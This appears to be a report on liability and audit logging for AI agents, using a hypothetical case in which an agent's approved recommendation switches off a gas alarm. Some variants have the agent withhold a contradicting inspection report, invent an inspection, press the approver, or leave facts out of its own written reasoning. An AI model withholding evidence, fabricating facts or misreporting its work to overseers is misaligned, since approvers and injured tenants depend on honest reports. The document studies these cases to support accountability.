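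Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as representatives of whoever deploys them, since companies would otherwise have a reason to replace staff with software that absolves them of mistakes. He cites Air Canada, which refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. That case is narrower than Schneier's proposal, because the chatbot was speaking to a customer on the airline's behalf, but his concern about incentives is sound, and negligence law can partly address it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply two American grounds for suing an employer directly, negligent selection and negligent supervision, to companies that choose an unsuitable AI agent or fail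 to monitor it.

The final statement also discusses non-delegable duties, which a party cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. A hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool may be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool, even if the trust took every reasonable precaution. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) notes that such duties are rare and gives prisons, care homes and schools as other possible settings. Tenants of ordinary flats are not in their landlord's care in the same way, so they would probably need a statutory safety duty to claim on this basis.

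A developer's own duty depends on what it makes. According to the Taskforce, the developer of a tool that helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect, and would cause harm. The harder a mistake is for an approver to notice, the stronger the case that the developer owes a duty. This helps the tenants in version B, where the approver could not have noticed from the screen that a report was missing. The maker of a general-purpose model is much less likely to owe a duty, since people can use the model for almost anything. If the building's agent runs on another firm's model, the tenants should probably sue the firm that built the agent.

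The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes it as saying that much depends on the supervision that somebody exercised or should have exercised. A developer might argue that an agent needing approval isn't autonomous, which is fair if the approver can judge the requests but unconvincing if they click through sixty in a morning.

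When a bad actor misuses the system, as in version F, the presumption is reversed, and the developer is unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse that it could and should have prevented. The Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a powerful AI model could do far more damage than misuse of a knife.

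When the but-for test fails, courts may fall back on material contribution. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, that discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. If neither plant's waste would have crossed the threshold alone, each plant is already a but-for cause. The principle is more useful with three plants when any two would have been enough, because then no single plant is a but-for cause. The tenants don't need the principle for the recommendation or the approval, since the alarm would have stayed on if either had been missing.

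Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) illustrates contributory negligence with a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. A court would probably reduce the driver's damages. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that non-commercial users are less likely to have their damages reduced in this way.

The Taskforce also says that failing to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent, so the company could not have improved its legal position by removing the manager from the process. If nobody was at fault and no strict liability rule applies, the tenants bear the loss.

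### When software is a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes much further by extending no-fault liability for defects to software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so one wrong recommendation like that in version A would not necessarily make an agent defective. An agent that conceals inspection reports or invents inspections is more likely to count as defective. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise from its later updates. English law is less settled on updates, but the UK Taskforce suggests that issuing them may help to create a duty of care.

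Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party's act and a defect together cause the damage. If the flats were in an EU country and the agent was defective, the tenants could recover full compensation from the developer, however careless the manager had been in approving the action. The developer would then have to use national law to recover part of it from the company. If the gas injured the manager instead, a court could reduce or refuse the manager's compensation if the manager was at fault.

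A claimant who presents a plausible case can also ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. In Financier Worldwide's *Risks and responsibilities*, a lawyer named Chandler says they are meant to solve the "black box problem" of not knowing how an AI system reached its output.

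The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not lost profits. It makes mainly manufacturers liable, so a company that only deploys an agent is not normally liable under it unless the company has substantially modified the product. The tenants' claim against the company would still depend on national negligence law. The Law Commission is reviewing whether the English rule on defective products should cover pure software.

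### Two defences that courts and legislators have rejected

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely because the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The statute allows other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a developer could still argue that the manager who approved the action was at fault.

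A German court has rejected a defence that is closer to blaming the approver. In a judgment of 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. The overviews had connected the publishers with scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the pages they linked to made that connection.

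Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI answers blindly. The court replied that a reader's ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally remove liability for making it. The overview was complete and gave readers no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link. A developer faces the same difficulty if it promotes its agent as saving managers from reading records and then blames a manager for not reading them.

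Like the tenants, the publishers were harmed by a statement that someone else, in their case the person searching, was supposed to check. The ruling is a limited precedent for the tenants, though. It is an interim injunction, so the court awarded no damages, and the German rule it applied did not depend on whether Google was at fault. An ordinary search engine user also has no duty to verify the results, whereas the facilities manager is paid to make safety decisions.

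Four days later a Berlin court decided a trade mark case in Google's favour. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the overviews in that case, about cheap imitations of branded perfumes, stayed close to the linked search results, while the Munich ones added claims that the results did not contain. The fair summary in version A differs from the invented inspection in version C in the same way. Google said it would appeal the Munich decision, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

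Two US Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to liability. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act would protect developers from civil claims when a licensed professional uses their system to serve a client, provided the developer has published certain information about it. That would turn the learned intermediary idea from drug cases into near-immunity for developers, and leave professionals who approve AI recommendations with most of the liability. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

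### A driver, a carmaker and a jury

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a court divided responsibility between a driver and the maker of an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

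On 1 August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

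Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share of compensatory damages, so Tesla, found one-third responsible, owed a third of the $129 million. Under the English rule, the victims could have collected the full amount from Tesla, which would then have had to pursue McGee for the other two-thirds. English courts also rarely award punitive damages.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit. In July the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. The Chamber says it opposes any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March, according to Electrek, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

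The jury put 67% of the responsibility on the human but still held the maker liable. It would be a mistake to apply that share to approvers in general, because McGee took his eyes off the road, which any driver knows is dangerous. The manager in version B did nothing comparable, though the manager in version E, who had a clearly labelled report and time to read it, arguably did.

### Sorting cases by who made the plan

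Yao proposes dividing liability according to how the person and the AI system worked together. The proposal has three categories:

- **Autonomous drift.** The system pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves. The user's responsibility ends, and the developer is strictly liable for the defective design.
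- **Pure tool use.** The person controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product liability applies.
- **Collaborative planning.** The person and the system each contribute to the plan, and liability depends on who controlled what.

Collaborative planning has two forms. In one, the person sets a goal and the system chooses how to reach it. For example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. In the other form, the system gives advice and the person acts on it, as when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. For this form, Yao considers what the person could check. The developer may be liable for negligent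 misrepresentation if the system presented guesses as established facts, but the person bears more of the fault if the system marked them as unverified and the person ignored this.

Yao would classify a harmful step by asking whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals connected that goal to the step, whether the system had permission to take the step, and whether the step crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. The building's agent had the goal of reducing false alarms, switching off an alarm served that goal, the company had given the agent permission to do so, and the manager confirmed the step. The case is therefore collaborative planning, and mostly the second form. Yao's approach would put more liability on the developer in versions B and C and more on the manager in version E, which seems right. It helps less in version D, where the manager may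 have had all the information and simply given in.

The American misrepresentation rule that Yao cites, section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, fits the tenants' case poorly. It compensates people who lose money by relying on false information, but the tenants suffered harm to their health and did not rely on any information themselves. Section 311 would suit them better because it covers physical harm to third parties when someone acts on false information that was given negligently.

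The framework also covers users and developers in much more detail than deployers. Yao sometimes assigns liability to "the developer or deployer", but in the gas alarm case those two parties are disputing which of them should pay. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

### Can a formula divide the bill?

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a numerical measure of responsibility in 2004. A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was necessary, so k is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores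 1/6.

The agent's recommendation and the manager's approval were both necessary to switch off the alarm, so each scores 1. The company's decision to give the agent that power also scores 1. The scores correctly reflect that several parties can be fully responsible at once, but they can't be used to divide £300,000 because they don't have to add up to 1. They can also fall when more people are careless. If either of two managers could have approved the request and both did so without looking, each scores only 1/2.

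The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperative games, divides a total among the parties. It adds them one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. With only the recommendation and the approval, whichever is added second makes the whole difference, so each gets half of the £300,000 total, or £150,000. Including the company's grant of power as a third necessary contribution reduces each share to £100,000. If separate firms made the model and the agent, there are four shares of £75,000, and the developers' combined share rises from £100,000 to £150,000 only because there are now two of them.

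Neither formula accounts for fault. Each gives the same answer in versions B and E, even though the manager never saw the report in one and could have read it in the other. Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, by averaging a person's responsibility over the situations they thought possible before acting. A manager who saw a 1% chance that the approval would lead to an injury gets a blame score of 0.01. Chockler and Halpern recognise that a court may care more about what the person should have believed. But deciding what the manager should have believed means deciding whether the manager was careless, and the blame measure doesn't resolve that difficult question.

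### Dividing the £300,000 in versions B and E

A judge would weigh the faults and choose percentages. The shares below are illustrations, and another judge could reasonably choose different ones. They assume that English law applies, both the company and the developer were careless, both can pay, and no contract between them changes the split. In version B, they also assume that the manager would have refused after reading the missing report.

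| Situation | Manager's fault | Company's own fault | Developer's fault | Company pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: the developer knew that the agent left out contrary reports and told nobody | 0% | 40% | 60% | £120,000 | £180,000 |
| B: the developer had warned the company, which did nothing | 0% | 75% | 25% | £225,000 | £75,000 |
| E: the report was clearly labelled and the manager had time to read it | 60% | 15% | 25% | £225,000 | £75,000 |
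| E: the report was buried among twenty attachments on a busy morning | 10% | 50% | 40% | £180,000 | £120,000 |

In the first row, the developer pays more because it knew about the fault and was best placed to fix it. The company still pays £120,000 for letting one click disable a gas alarm with no second source of information. If the developer has warned the company, the company pays £105,000 more because it knew about the danger and kept the agent running. The developer still pays a quarter of the total because it kept supplying an agent with a fault it knew was dangerous.

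In the third row, the manager's carelessness accounts for £180,000, which the company pays as the manager's employer. The developer still bears a share because its agent recommended silencing the alarm without mentioning that an attached report contradicted that advice. In the last row, the manager could hardly have found the report, so most of the fault shifts to the company, which set the workload, and to the developer, which in this example designed the screen.

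The bills are identical in the second and third rows, although the manager is blameless in one and mostly to blame in the other. An employer therefore can't tell from what it paid whether to discipline the manager.

Changing the assumptions can affect the outcome more than changing the percentages. If the manager in version B would have approved even with the report on the screen, leaving it out did not cause the harm, and the developer pays only if another fault of its own contributed. If neither the company nor the developer was careless, the tenants would probably get nothing in England, but in an EU country they could still recover everything from the developer if the agent was defective. A contract can also shift the cost between the company and the developer. If an enforceable term limited the company's claim against the developer to £50,000, a company that had paid the tenants in full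 would still bear £250,000 in every row of the table.

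## What an oversight log must record

An oversight log records an AI agent's inputs, outputs and actions, and what the approver saw and decided. With only a record of the approval, an investigator can't distinguish the six versions of the gas alarm case. Before anything goes wrong, the company has to decide what else to record, because an investigator can't later recover what a screen showed if nobody saved it.

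### From legal question to log entry

| Question | Facts that decide it | Entries that would show them | What the entries cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the approval a real decision? | Whether the approver had the information, understanding, time and freedom to judge the request | The exact screen, the attachments the approver opened, the number of requests waiting, what followed earlier refusals | Whether the approver understood what they read |
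| Did the agent manipulate the approver? | Whether it deceived, withheld, pressed or exploited a weakness | Everything the agent retrieved, alongside everything it passed on, plus all earlier requests and warnings | Why the agent left something out, and whether the approver would otherwise have refused |
| Was the approver an innocent intermediary? | What the approver knew, who configured the agent, and what that person intended | What reached the approver, and every change to the agent's instructions and permissions, with the account that made it | What anybody intended, and who was really using the account |
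| Did the approval break the chain of causation? | Whether it was free, deliberate and informed, and whether others could foresee it | The exact screen, the time spent on it, the options offered, past approval rates | Whether the approver was paying attention |
| Did a tainted recommendation cause the decision? | Whether the approver had independent grounds for it | The source of each fact, other records the approver consulted, phone calls and site visits | Checks that nobody recorded |
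| How should the parties share liability? | What each party knew and could have prevented | Software versions, permissions, fault reports, warnings from the developer to the deployer | What division would be fair |

Most software logs list actions, so they are poor at revealing manipulation by omission. If the agent reads a report and ignores it, there is no resulting action to record. The log must therefore include every document the agent retrieved, including those it didn't use, so that an investigator can compare what the agent had with what the approver received.

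For innocent agency, the history of the AI agent's settings may matter more than anything that happened on the day of the approval. The person behind version F could have changed the agent's instructions weeks before the manager saw the request. The log can identify the account that made the change, but someone other than the account's owner may have been using it, so investigators would need other evidence to show who made the change.

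The log should also record what the manager did before each decision and whether anyone later found the recommendation wrong, because approval rates alone don't show whether the manager was exercising judgement.

Independent checks are hard to record because they often happen away from the screen. If a manager phones the inspection contractor, the approval system will have no record of the call unless it has a field for noting it. A note written before the accident is much better evidence than a recollection after it, so this field mostly helps careful managers.

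For all of these questions, the log must record both what the screen displayed and what the system executed.

### A mock log for version B

A short log of the morning in version B might contain these entries:

| No. | Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Settings register | Agent version 4.2 is running. Standing instruction: reduce false alarms. Last change: 3 March, operations director's account. |
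| 2 | 09:14:05 | Alarm system | Agent reads the history of gas alarm 7: three alerts in seven days. |
| 3 | 09:14:20 | Document store | Agent opens the manufacturer's guide, which mentions false alerts in older units. |
| 4 | 09:14:32 | Document store | Agent opens inspection report 212, two days old: "Alarm 7 tested. Responds correctly. No fault." Copy saved. |
| 5 | 09:15:10 | Agent | Recommends switching off alarm 7 as faulty. Cites the alert history and the guide. |
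| 6 | 09:31:40 | Approval system | Manager opens the request. Image of screen saved. Attachments: alert history, guide. Options: approve, refuse, request inspection. Eleven other requests waiting. |
| 7 | 09:32:15 | Approval system | Manager opens the alert history. |
| 8 | 09:33:02 | Approval system | Manager approves. |
| 9 | 09:33:04 | Alarm system | Alarm 7 is off. |

An investigator can find the omission by comparing entry 4 with entries 5 and 6. The agent had the inspection report 38 seconds before it made its recommendation, but neither the recommendation nor the manager's screen included the report. Without entry 4, the case would look like version A, in which the agent fairly described evidence that misled it.

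The document store, rather than the agent, recorded entry 4, because an agent that leaves a report out of its recommendation might also leave it out of an account of its work. The saved copy also matters, because "report 212 opened" alone would prove little if the contractor had since replaced the file with a corrected one.

The same log would distinguish most of the other versions. In version E, entry 6 would list report 212 among the attachments, and no later entry would show the manager opening it. In version C, entry 5 would contain a claim about an engineer's visit with no source earlier in the log. In version D, entries 5 and 6 would appear several times, probably with fuller warnings each time. In version F, an investigator would start with the change to the settings in entry 1, provided the person had gone through the settings register.

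The log still lacks some important facts. The manager spent 82 seconds on the request, but might have spent a minute of that on the phone. The contractor might have emailed the inspection report to the manager the day before, which would make the manager far more blameworthy, but only the company's email records would show it. The log also can't show whether the manager would have refused after reading the report. The third option on the screen gives a hint, because a manager who often used it to request inspections would probably have requested one here.

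### What the EU rules require

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation in use. Like the Act's oversight duties, this requirement will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The law that postponed it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

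Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Even if the building's agent counted as high-risk, its developer could argue that the log need not identify the manager, let alone preserve what the manager's screen showed. An investigator could reply that the system's operation isn't traceable without a record of the approval, but nobody yet knows which argument would win.

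Article 19, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26, as published by the European Commission, sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for evidence about an injury, since injured people in England, for comparison, normally have three years to start a claim. If a company deletes everything at six months, it might lose the only evidence that its manager was careful, and the tenants might lose the only evidence that the agent had the report. An EU court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence in a product liability case, but only if the evidence still exists.

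The words "under their control" can also leave the record split between the developer and the company. If the developer runs the agent on its own servers and the company runs the approval system, the developer may hold entries 2 to 5 and the company entries 6 to 8. Each could comply fully with the Act while holding a log that doesn't show the omission. Their contract should specify who combines the two logs and how quickly.

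Deployers will also have to show that they have assigned oversight to suitable people. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof. It says the real evidence is a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers intervention, how problems are escalated, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Companies can have all of this in place before the first request arrives, and much of it would help a manager show that they had no power to refuse.

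### Standards and shared principles

Technical standards could fill in details that Article 12 leaves open. A high-risk system that conforms to an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But according to the European Parliament, all of these standards except the one on quality management were still in development in October 2026. Developers therefore have no harmonised template for a log.

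Experts from companies, governments and universities agreed on ten principles for managing agents after meeting in Singapore in May 2026. One is auditability, which means authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a task and afterwards. The developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool use, outputs and outcomes, along with rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. The deployer should adapt the logging to its own setting and protect the log from tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

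The reference to retrieved information is the most useful part for version B, and it goes further than Article 12. The experts treat legibility as a separate principle because an investigator may be able to reconstruct what an agent did without understanding it. Neither principle is binding. The scheme also concentrates on the agent, so a developer could follow its logging advice closely without recording how many requests the manager had waiting.

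Some of the necessary technology is already in use. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing common conventions for recording what agents do, so that investigators can read logs from different suppliers together. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests to websites, which lets a site confirm that a request came from that agent. The signature doesn't identify the person who gave the agent its instructions.

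### How much of the chain a log can recover

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) proposes ways to measure whether a log is good enough. An auditor needs to know what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A log can fail on any one of these while doing well on the others. For example, it might show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the answer. Or it might show an email and the human approval for it, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft. The auditor then couldn't tell an ordinary approval from a second attempt to get around the rule.

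Two of the measures concern responsibility. For each action, Nian and colleagues imagine a chain that runs from whatever carried out the action back to whoever originally set it in motion. *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the log identifies the whole chain:

attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

*Attribution chain depth* is the average number of links the log identifies, counting back from the action and stopping at the first gap.

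Suppose the building's agent takes ten actions, each with the same four links: the alarm's control software, the agent, the manager who approved the action, and the director who set the agent's task. One log identifies all four links for six actions but only the first two for the other four. Its completeness is 6/10, or 60%, and its depth is (6 × 4 + 4 × 2)/10 = 3.2. Another log identifies the first three links for all ten actions. Its depth is nearly as high, at 3.0, but its completeness is zero because it doesn't identify the director for any action. In version F, the director is the person investigators would most want to find.

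An average can also hide an incomplete record of a dangerous action. If switching off the gas alarm is one of the four incomplete actions in the first log, the log's 60% completeness does not help the tenants. A company would do better to require complete chains for every dangerous action and accept gaps in records about the corridor lights. Even a complete chain shows only who took part, so it records the careful manager in version B and the careless one in version E in the same way.

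Nian and colleagues also prove that a log can't settle whether an agent complied with a rule if the rule depends on a fact missing from the relevant entries, however many other events the log records. Suppose the company requires the agent to show the manager every inspection report it finds. If the log omits retrieved documents, an auditor can't use it to determine whether the agent broke that rule. The limit is easy to forget when a supplier advertises the volume of its logging.

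The approach works only for rules that a machine can check, such as "Show every inspection report." Much of the law on manipulation consists of rules like "Do not give a misleading impression," which a machine cannot check.

Recording all this need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each action before it happens, checks it against the rules and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Its records identified the immediate actor well but only part of the chain behind it, so the director in the example might still be missing. The tests used the researchers' own tools, and the researchers have not yet fully audited a working system.

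### Computing responsibility from the record

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system that calculates responsibility from the log when AI systems, robots and human supervisors work together. Participants sign each message, cite the earlier messages they are acting on and state the message's intended effect. The system then seals the messages so that later changes can be detected.

After an accident, Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It grades the rest with a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. It then reruns the events without each suspected cause and reports the cause only if the risk of the accident falls. The result has four parts that follow the law of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. It can therefore show that somebody broke a rule but that this made no difference, which naming a single culprit cannot.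 Du and Chen intend it to inform legal judgement, not replace it.

If somebody deletes messages, Audita reports a wider range of possible responsibility, so people can't clear themselves by destroying evidence. In experiments on groups of language models solving maths problems, it cut the errors of AI judges by about two-thirds. On simulated incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents, it recovered exactly the responsibility that the researchers had built in. It also blamed nobody for genuine accidents, whereas the AI judges always blamed someone.

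The gas alarm case would be harder because Audita's exact results depend on rerunning everything involved, and the facilities manager's decision can't be rerun. An investigator could rerun the agent with an instruction to include report 212 and see what the screen would have shown, but would have to rely on testimony and judgement to decide what the manager would have done after seeing it.

The omission in version B also creates a problem with citations. Audita traces an accident backwards through the messages that each participant cited, and the agent's recommendation would not cite the report that the agent ignored. Audita can treat a failure to act as a cause, but only if the participant had a duty to act, so before the accident somebody would have to register a duty to pass on contrary reports. The choice of duties strongly affects the verdict, because Audita finds a participant culpable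 only for breaching one. If the company registers a duty on managers to check every record but none on itself to limit their workload, the manager will get the blame even though the calculation is correct.

Du and Chen also assume that all influence passes through the recorded channel. If someone remarked in the corridor that the director was tired of false alarms, that remark would not appear in the result.

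### Tracing an action to earlier evidence

A long log is of little use if nobody can find the relevant entry. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a question about an agent's action and finds the earlier step that answers it. In one example, an agent cancels a flight reservation. An auditor who asks which policy led to the cancellation needs the rule about the number of passengers, while one who asks where the reservation number came from needs the customer's first message. Earlier methods looked for a single most important step, which can't be the right answer to both questions.

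The system uses three small language models to rank the steps. When the small models disagree, a larger one chooses among their top candidates. The system doesn't need access to the model that ran the agent, which helps when that model belongs to another company. It found the right source for 64.5% of test questions, compared with 60.4% for the best commercial model that Liu and colleagues tried. It is a good way to decide which log entries to read first, but it is wrong more than a third of the time, so nobody should discipline a manager based on its answer.

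Liu and colleagues say that their method traces the visible history of an action, not its causes inside the model. A document can look like the obvious basis for a recommendation without having influenced it. Finding the source of a mistake also doesn't settle who was responsible. For example, a contractor may have written a wrong report despite being careful, and the company may have been careless in relying on it.

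Version B shows another limit. An auditor who asked what the recommendation to switch off alarm 7 was based on would probably get the alert history. That answer is correct but unhelpful, because the complaint is that the recommendation was not based on the inspection report. The auditor needs to ask what evidence the agent retrieved against switching off the alarm, and can find it without any AI by comparing entries 4 and 5.

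### The agent's written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can preserve it. In version B, the reasoning might include "The report predates the latest alert, so it no longer applies," which would suggest that the agent misjudged the evidence. If it included "Mentioning the report would delay approval," that would suggest that the agent withheld the report to avoid a delay, which is much worse and would give the developer a defect to look for.

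The written reasoning may not show why the agent acted. Anthropic's researchers have found that models' written reasoning does not always reflect the reasoning they use. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The report drew on 25 expert interviews, according to the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

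A company should keep the agent's written reasoning but not rely on it to clear anybody, because an incriminating sentence is stronger evidence than an innocent one. If the agent wrote that mentioning a report would delay approval, investigators have a strong lead, though they should still test it. They learn little from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious, because the agent may have left the report out for reasons it never wrote down.

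A better test is to run the agent again many times, varying whether it has the report or how certain approval is. To make this possible, the log must identify the exact model version, the instructions, the settings and the documents as they stood that morning. The developer must also keep the old model available, which it may not want to do after releasing a better one. The company could ask for this in the contract, at least for agents that control safety equipment.

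### Who keeps the log

The company that runs the flats would often hold most of the log, and after the accident it would have an interest in what the log shows. If the log shows that the inspection report was on the manager's screen, the case is version E and the manager looks careless; otherwise, attention turns to the company and the developer. The developer has a similar interest in any part of the log it holds.

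Nian and colleagues grade the protection of logs from 0 to 3. At level 0, anybody with access can alter an entry without leaving a trace. A level 1 log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds hashes, which are short codes calculated from the text of an entry. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links that follow. At level 3, digital signatures also let an outsider verify the record without trusting the system that produced it. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection against undetected changes.

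An oversight log has to be protected against tampering from the moment each entry is written. If the log is signed the day after an accident, someone could have changed it overnight. Even a signature made immediately shows only that the entry hasn't changed since, not that it was accurate. For example, the approval system could have recorded a different screen from the one the approver saw.

It would be sensible for the company to send the latest hash to its insurer or another outsider every hour. The outsider wouldn't see the tenants' data or the manager's decisions, but could later confirm that the log the company produced was the original. In Du and Chen's design, the manufacturer, the operator, the insurer and the regulator likewise all hold the code that seals the record. Sharing the hash makes tampering easy to detect, but it doesn't force the company to hand over the log, so the tenants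 might still need a court order.

### Recording the approver

A click proves that the manager approved the action but doesn't show whether they understood it. The approval system could also record which paragraphs were on the screen and for how long. That would be better evidence, but a person can look at a paragraph for a minute without taking it in. For the most dangerous actions, it may be better to ask the manager to type a sentence explaining the decision. A sentence such as "Three alerts, no gas found on any visit" shows some thought and gives an investigator a claim to check. If the company demands an explanation for every request, people will start pasting in the same one.

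Closely recording approvers is also workplace surveillance, and it can damage the decisions it is meant to document. A manager whose refusals and response times appear on a weekly chart may approve faster to improve the figures. The log then weakens the manager's freedom to refuse, which is one of the conditions for a real approval. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this notice doesn't reduce the surveillance.

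European data protection law generally requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with this principle, and suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access as possible solutions. They have not shown which of these would keep a log useful as evidence.

An oversight log should record the agent in at least roughly as much detail as the person who approves its actions. A log that times the manager to the second but doesn't record what the agent retrieved mainly collects evidence against the manager. For the gas alarm, the most valuable entry was about report 212 and contained no information about the manager. A company worried about surveillance can therefore start by recording the agent fully, keep detailed records of approvers only for actions that could injure somebody, and open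 those records only after an incident or a complaint. It would still need some routine figures, such as the number of requests per person, but it can collect those for the whole team without ranking individuals.

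## How audits and incident investigations should attribute harm

Courts, investigators and auditors may all study the approval that silenced the gas alarm, but for different purposes. Courts decide who compensates the tenants and whether anyone deserves punishment. Investigators find out what to change so that the same thing doesn't happen again. Auditors check whether the company's controls work, preferably before anyone gets hurt.

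A court has to identify a legally responsible party and can stop once it has enough to decide the claim, but investigators have more freedom. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes prevention as the main goal of incident analysis, so an investigator can recommend a second signature for gas alarms even if nobody was careless in not requiring one.

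An auditor can run tests without waiting for an accident. For example, an auditor could give the building's agent harmless test cases in which one report contradicts all the other evidence, and count how often that report reaches the manager's screen. Auditors can also test automatic controls. Hossain and colleagues built a program that blocks an agent's action if it would break the user's restrictions or if its effects are unclear. With one agent, the program cut the number of malicious test runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120. It also reduced the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 104 to 100 out of 120.

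Prosecuting or disciplining people after an incident can make it harder to learn what happened. *Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) describes a 1999 pipeline explosion near Bellingham, Washington, that killed three people. Federal prosecutors began a criminal inquiry while safety investigators were still at work, and several of the operator's employees then refused to answer questions from either. In New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit recording from a fatal 1995 crash, and pilots began disabling their recorders. Dekker also cites a 50% drop in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. A facilities manager who expects the oversight log to end up in a disciplinary file has a similar reason not to write candid notes in it.

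Dekker suggests having a separate safety team handle incidents, so that the employee's supervisor isn't necessarily the first to deal with them. Dekker also warns that protecting reports can shut out people with a good reason to see them, such as patients' families. One compromise would be to keep the manager's interview with the safety team confidential but give the tenants the log.

### Why "human error" is a poor place to stop

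In version B, the agent left out the report that the alarm was sound. If an investigation concluded only that the manager had failed to check, the company might retrain or replace the manager, but whoever did the job would still have the same screen, queue of requests and agent.

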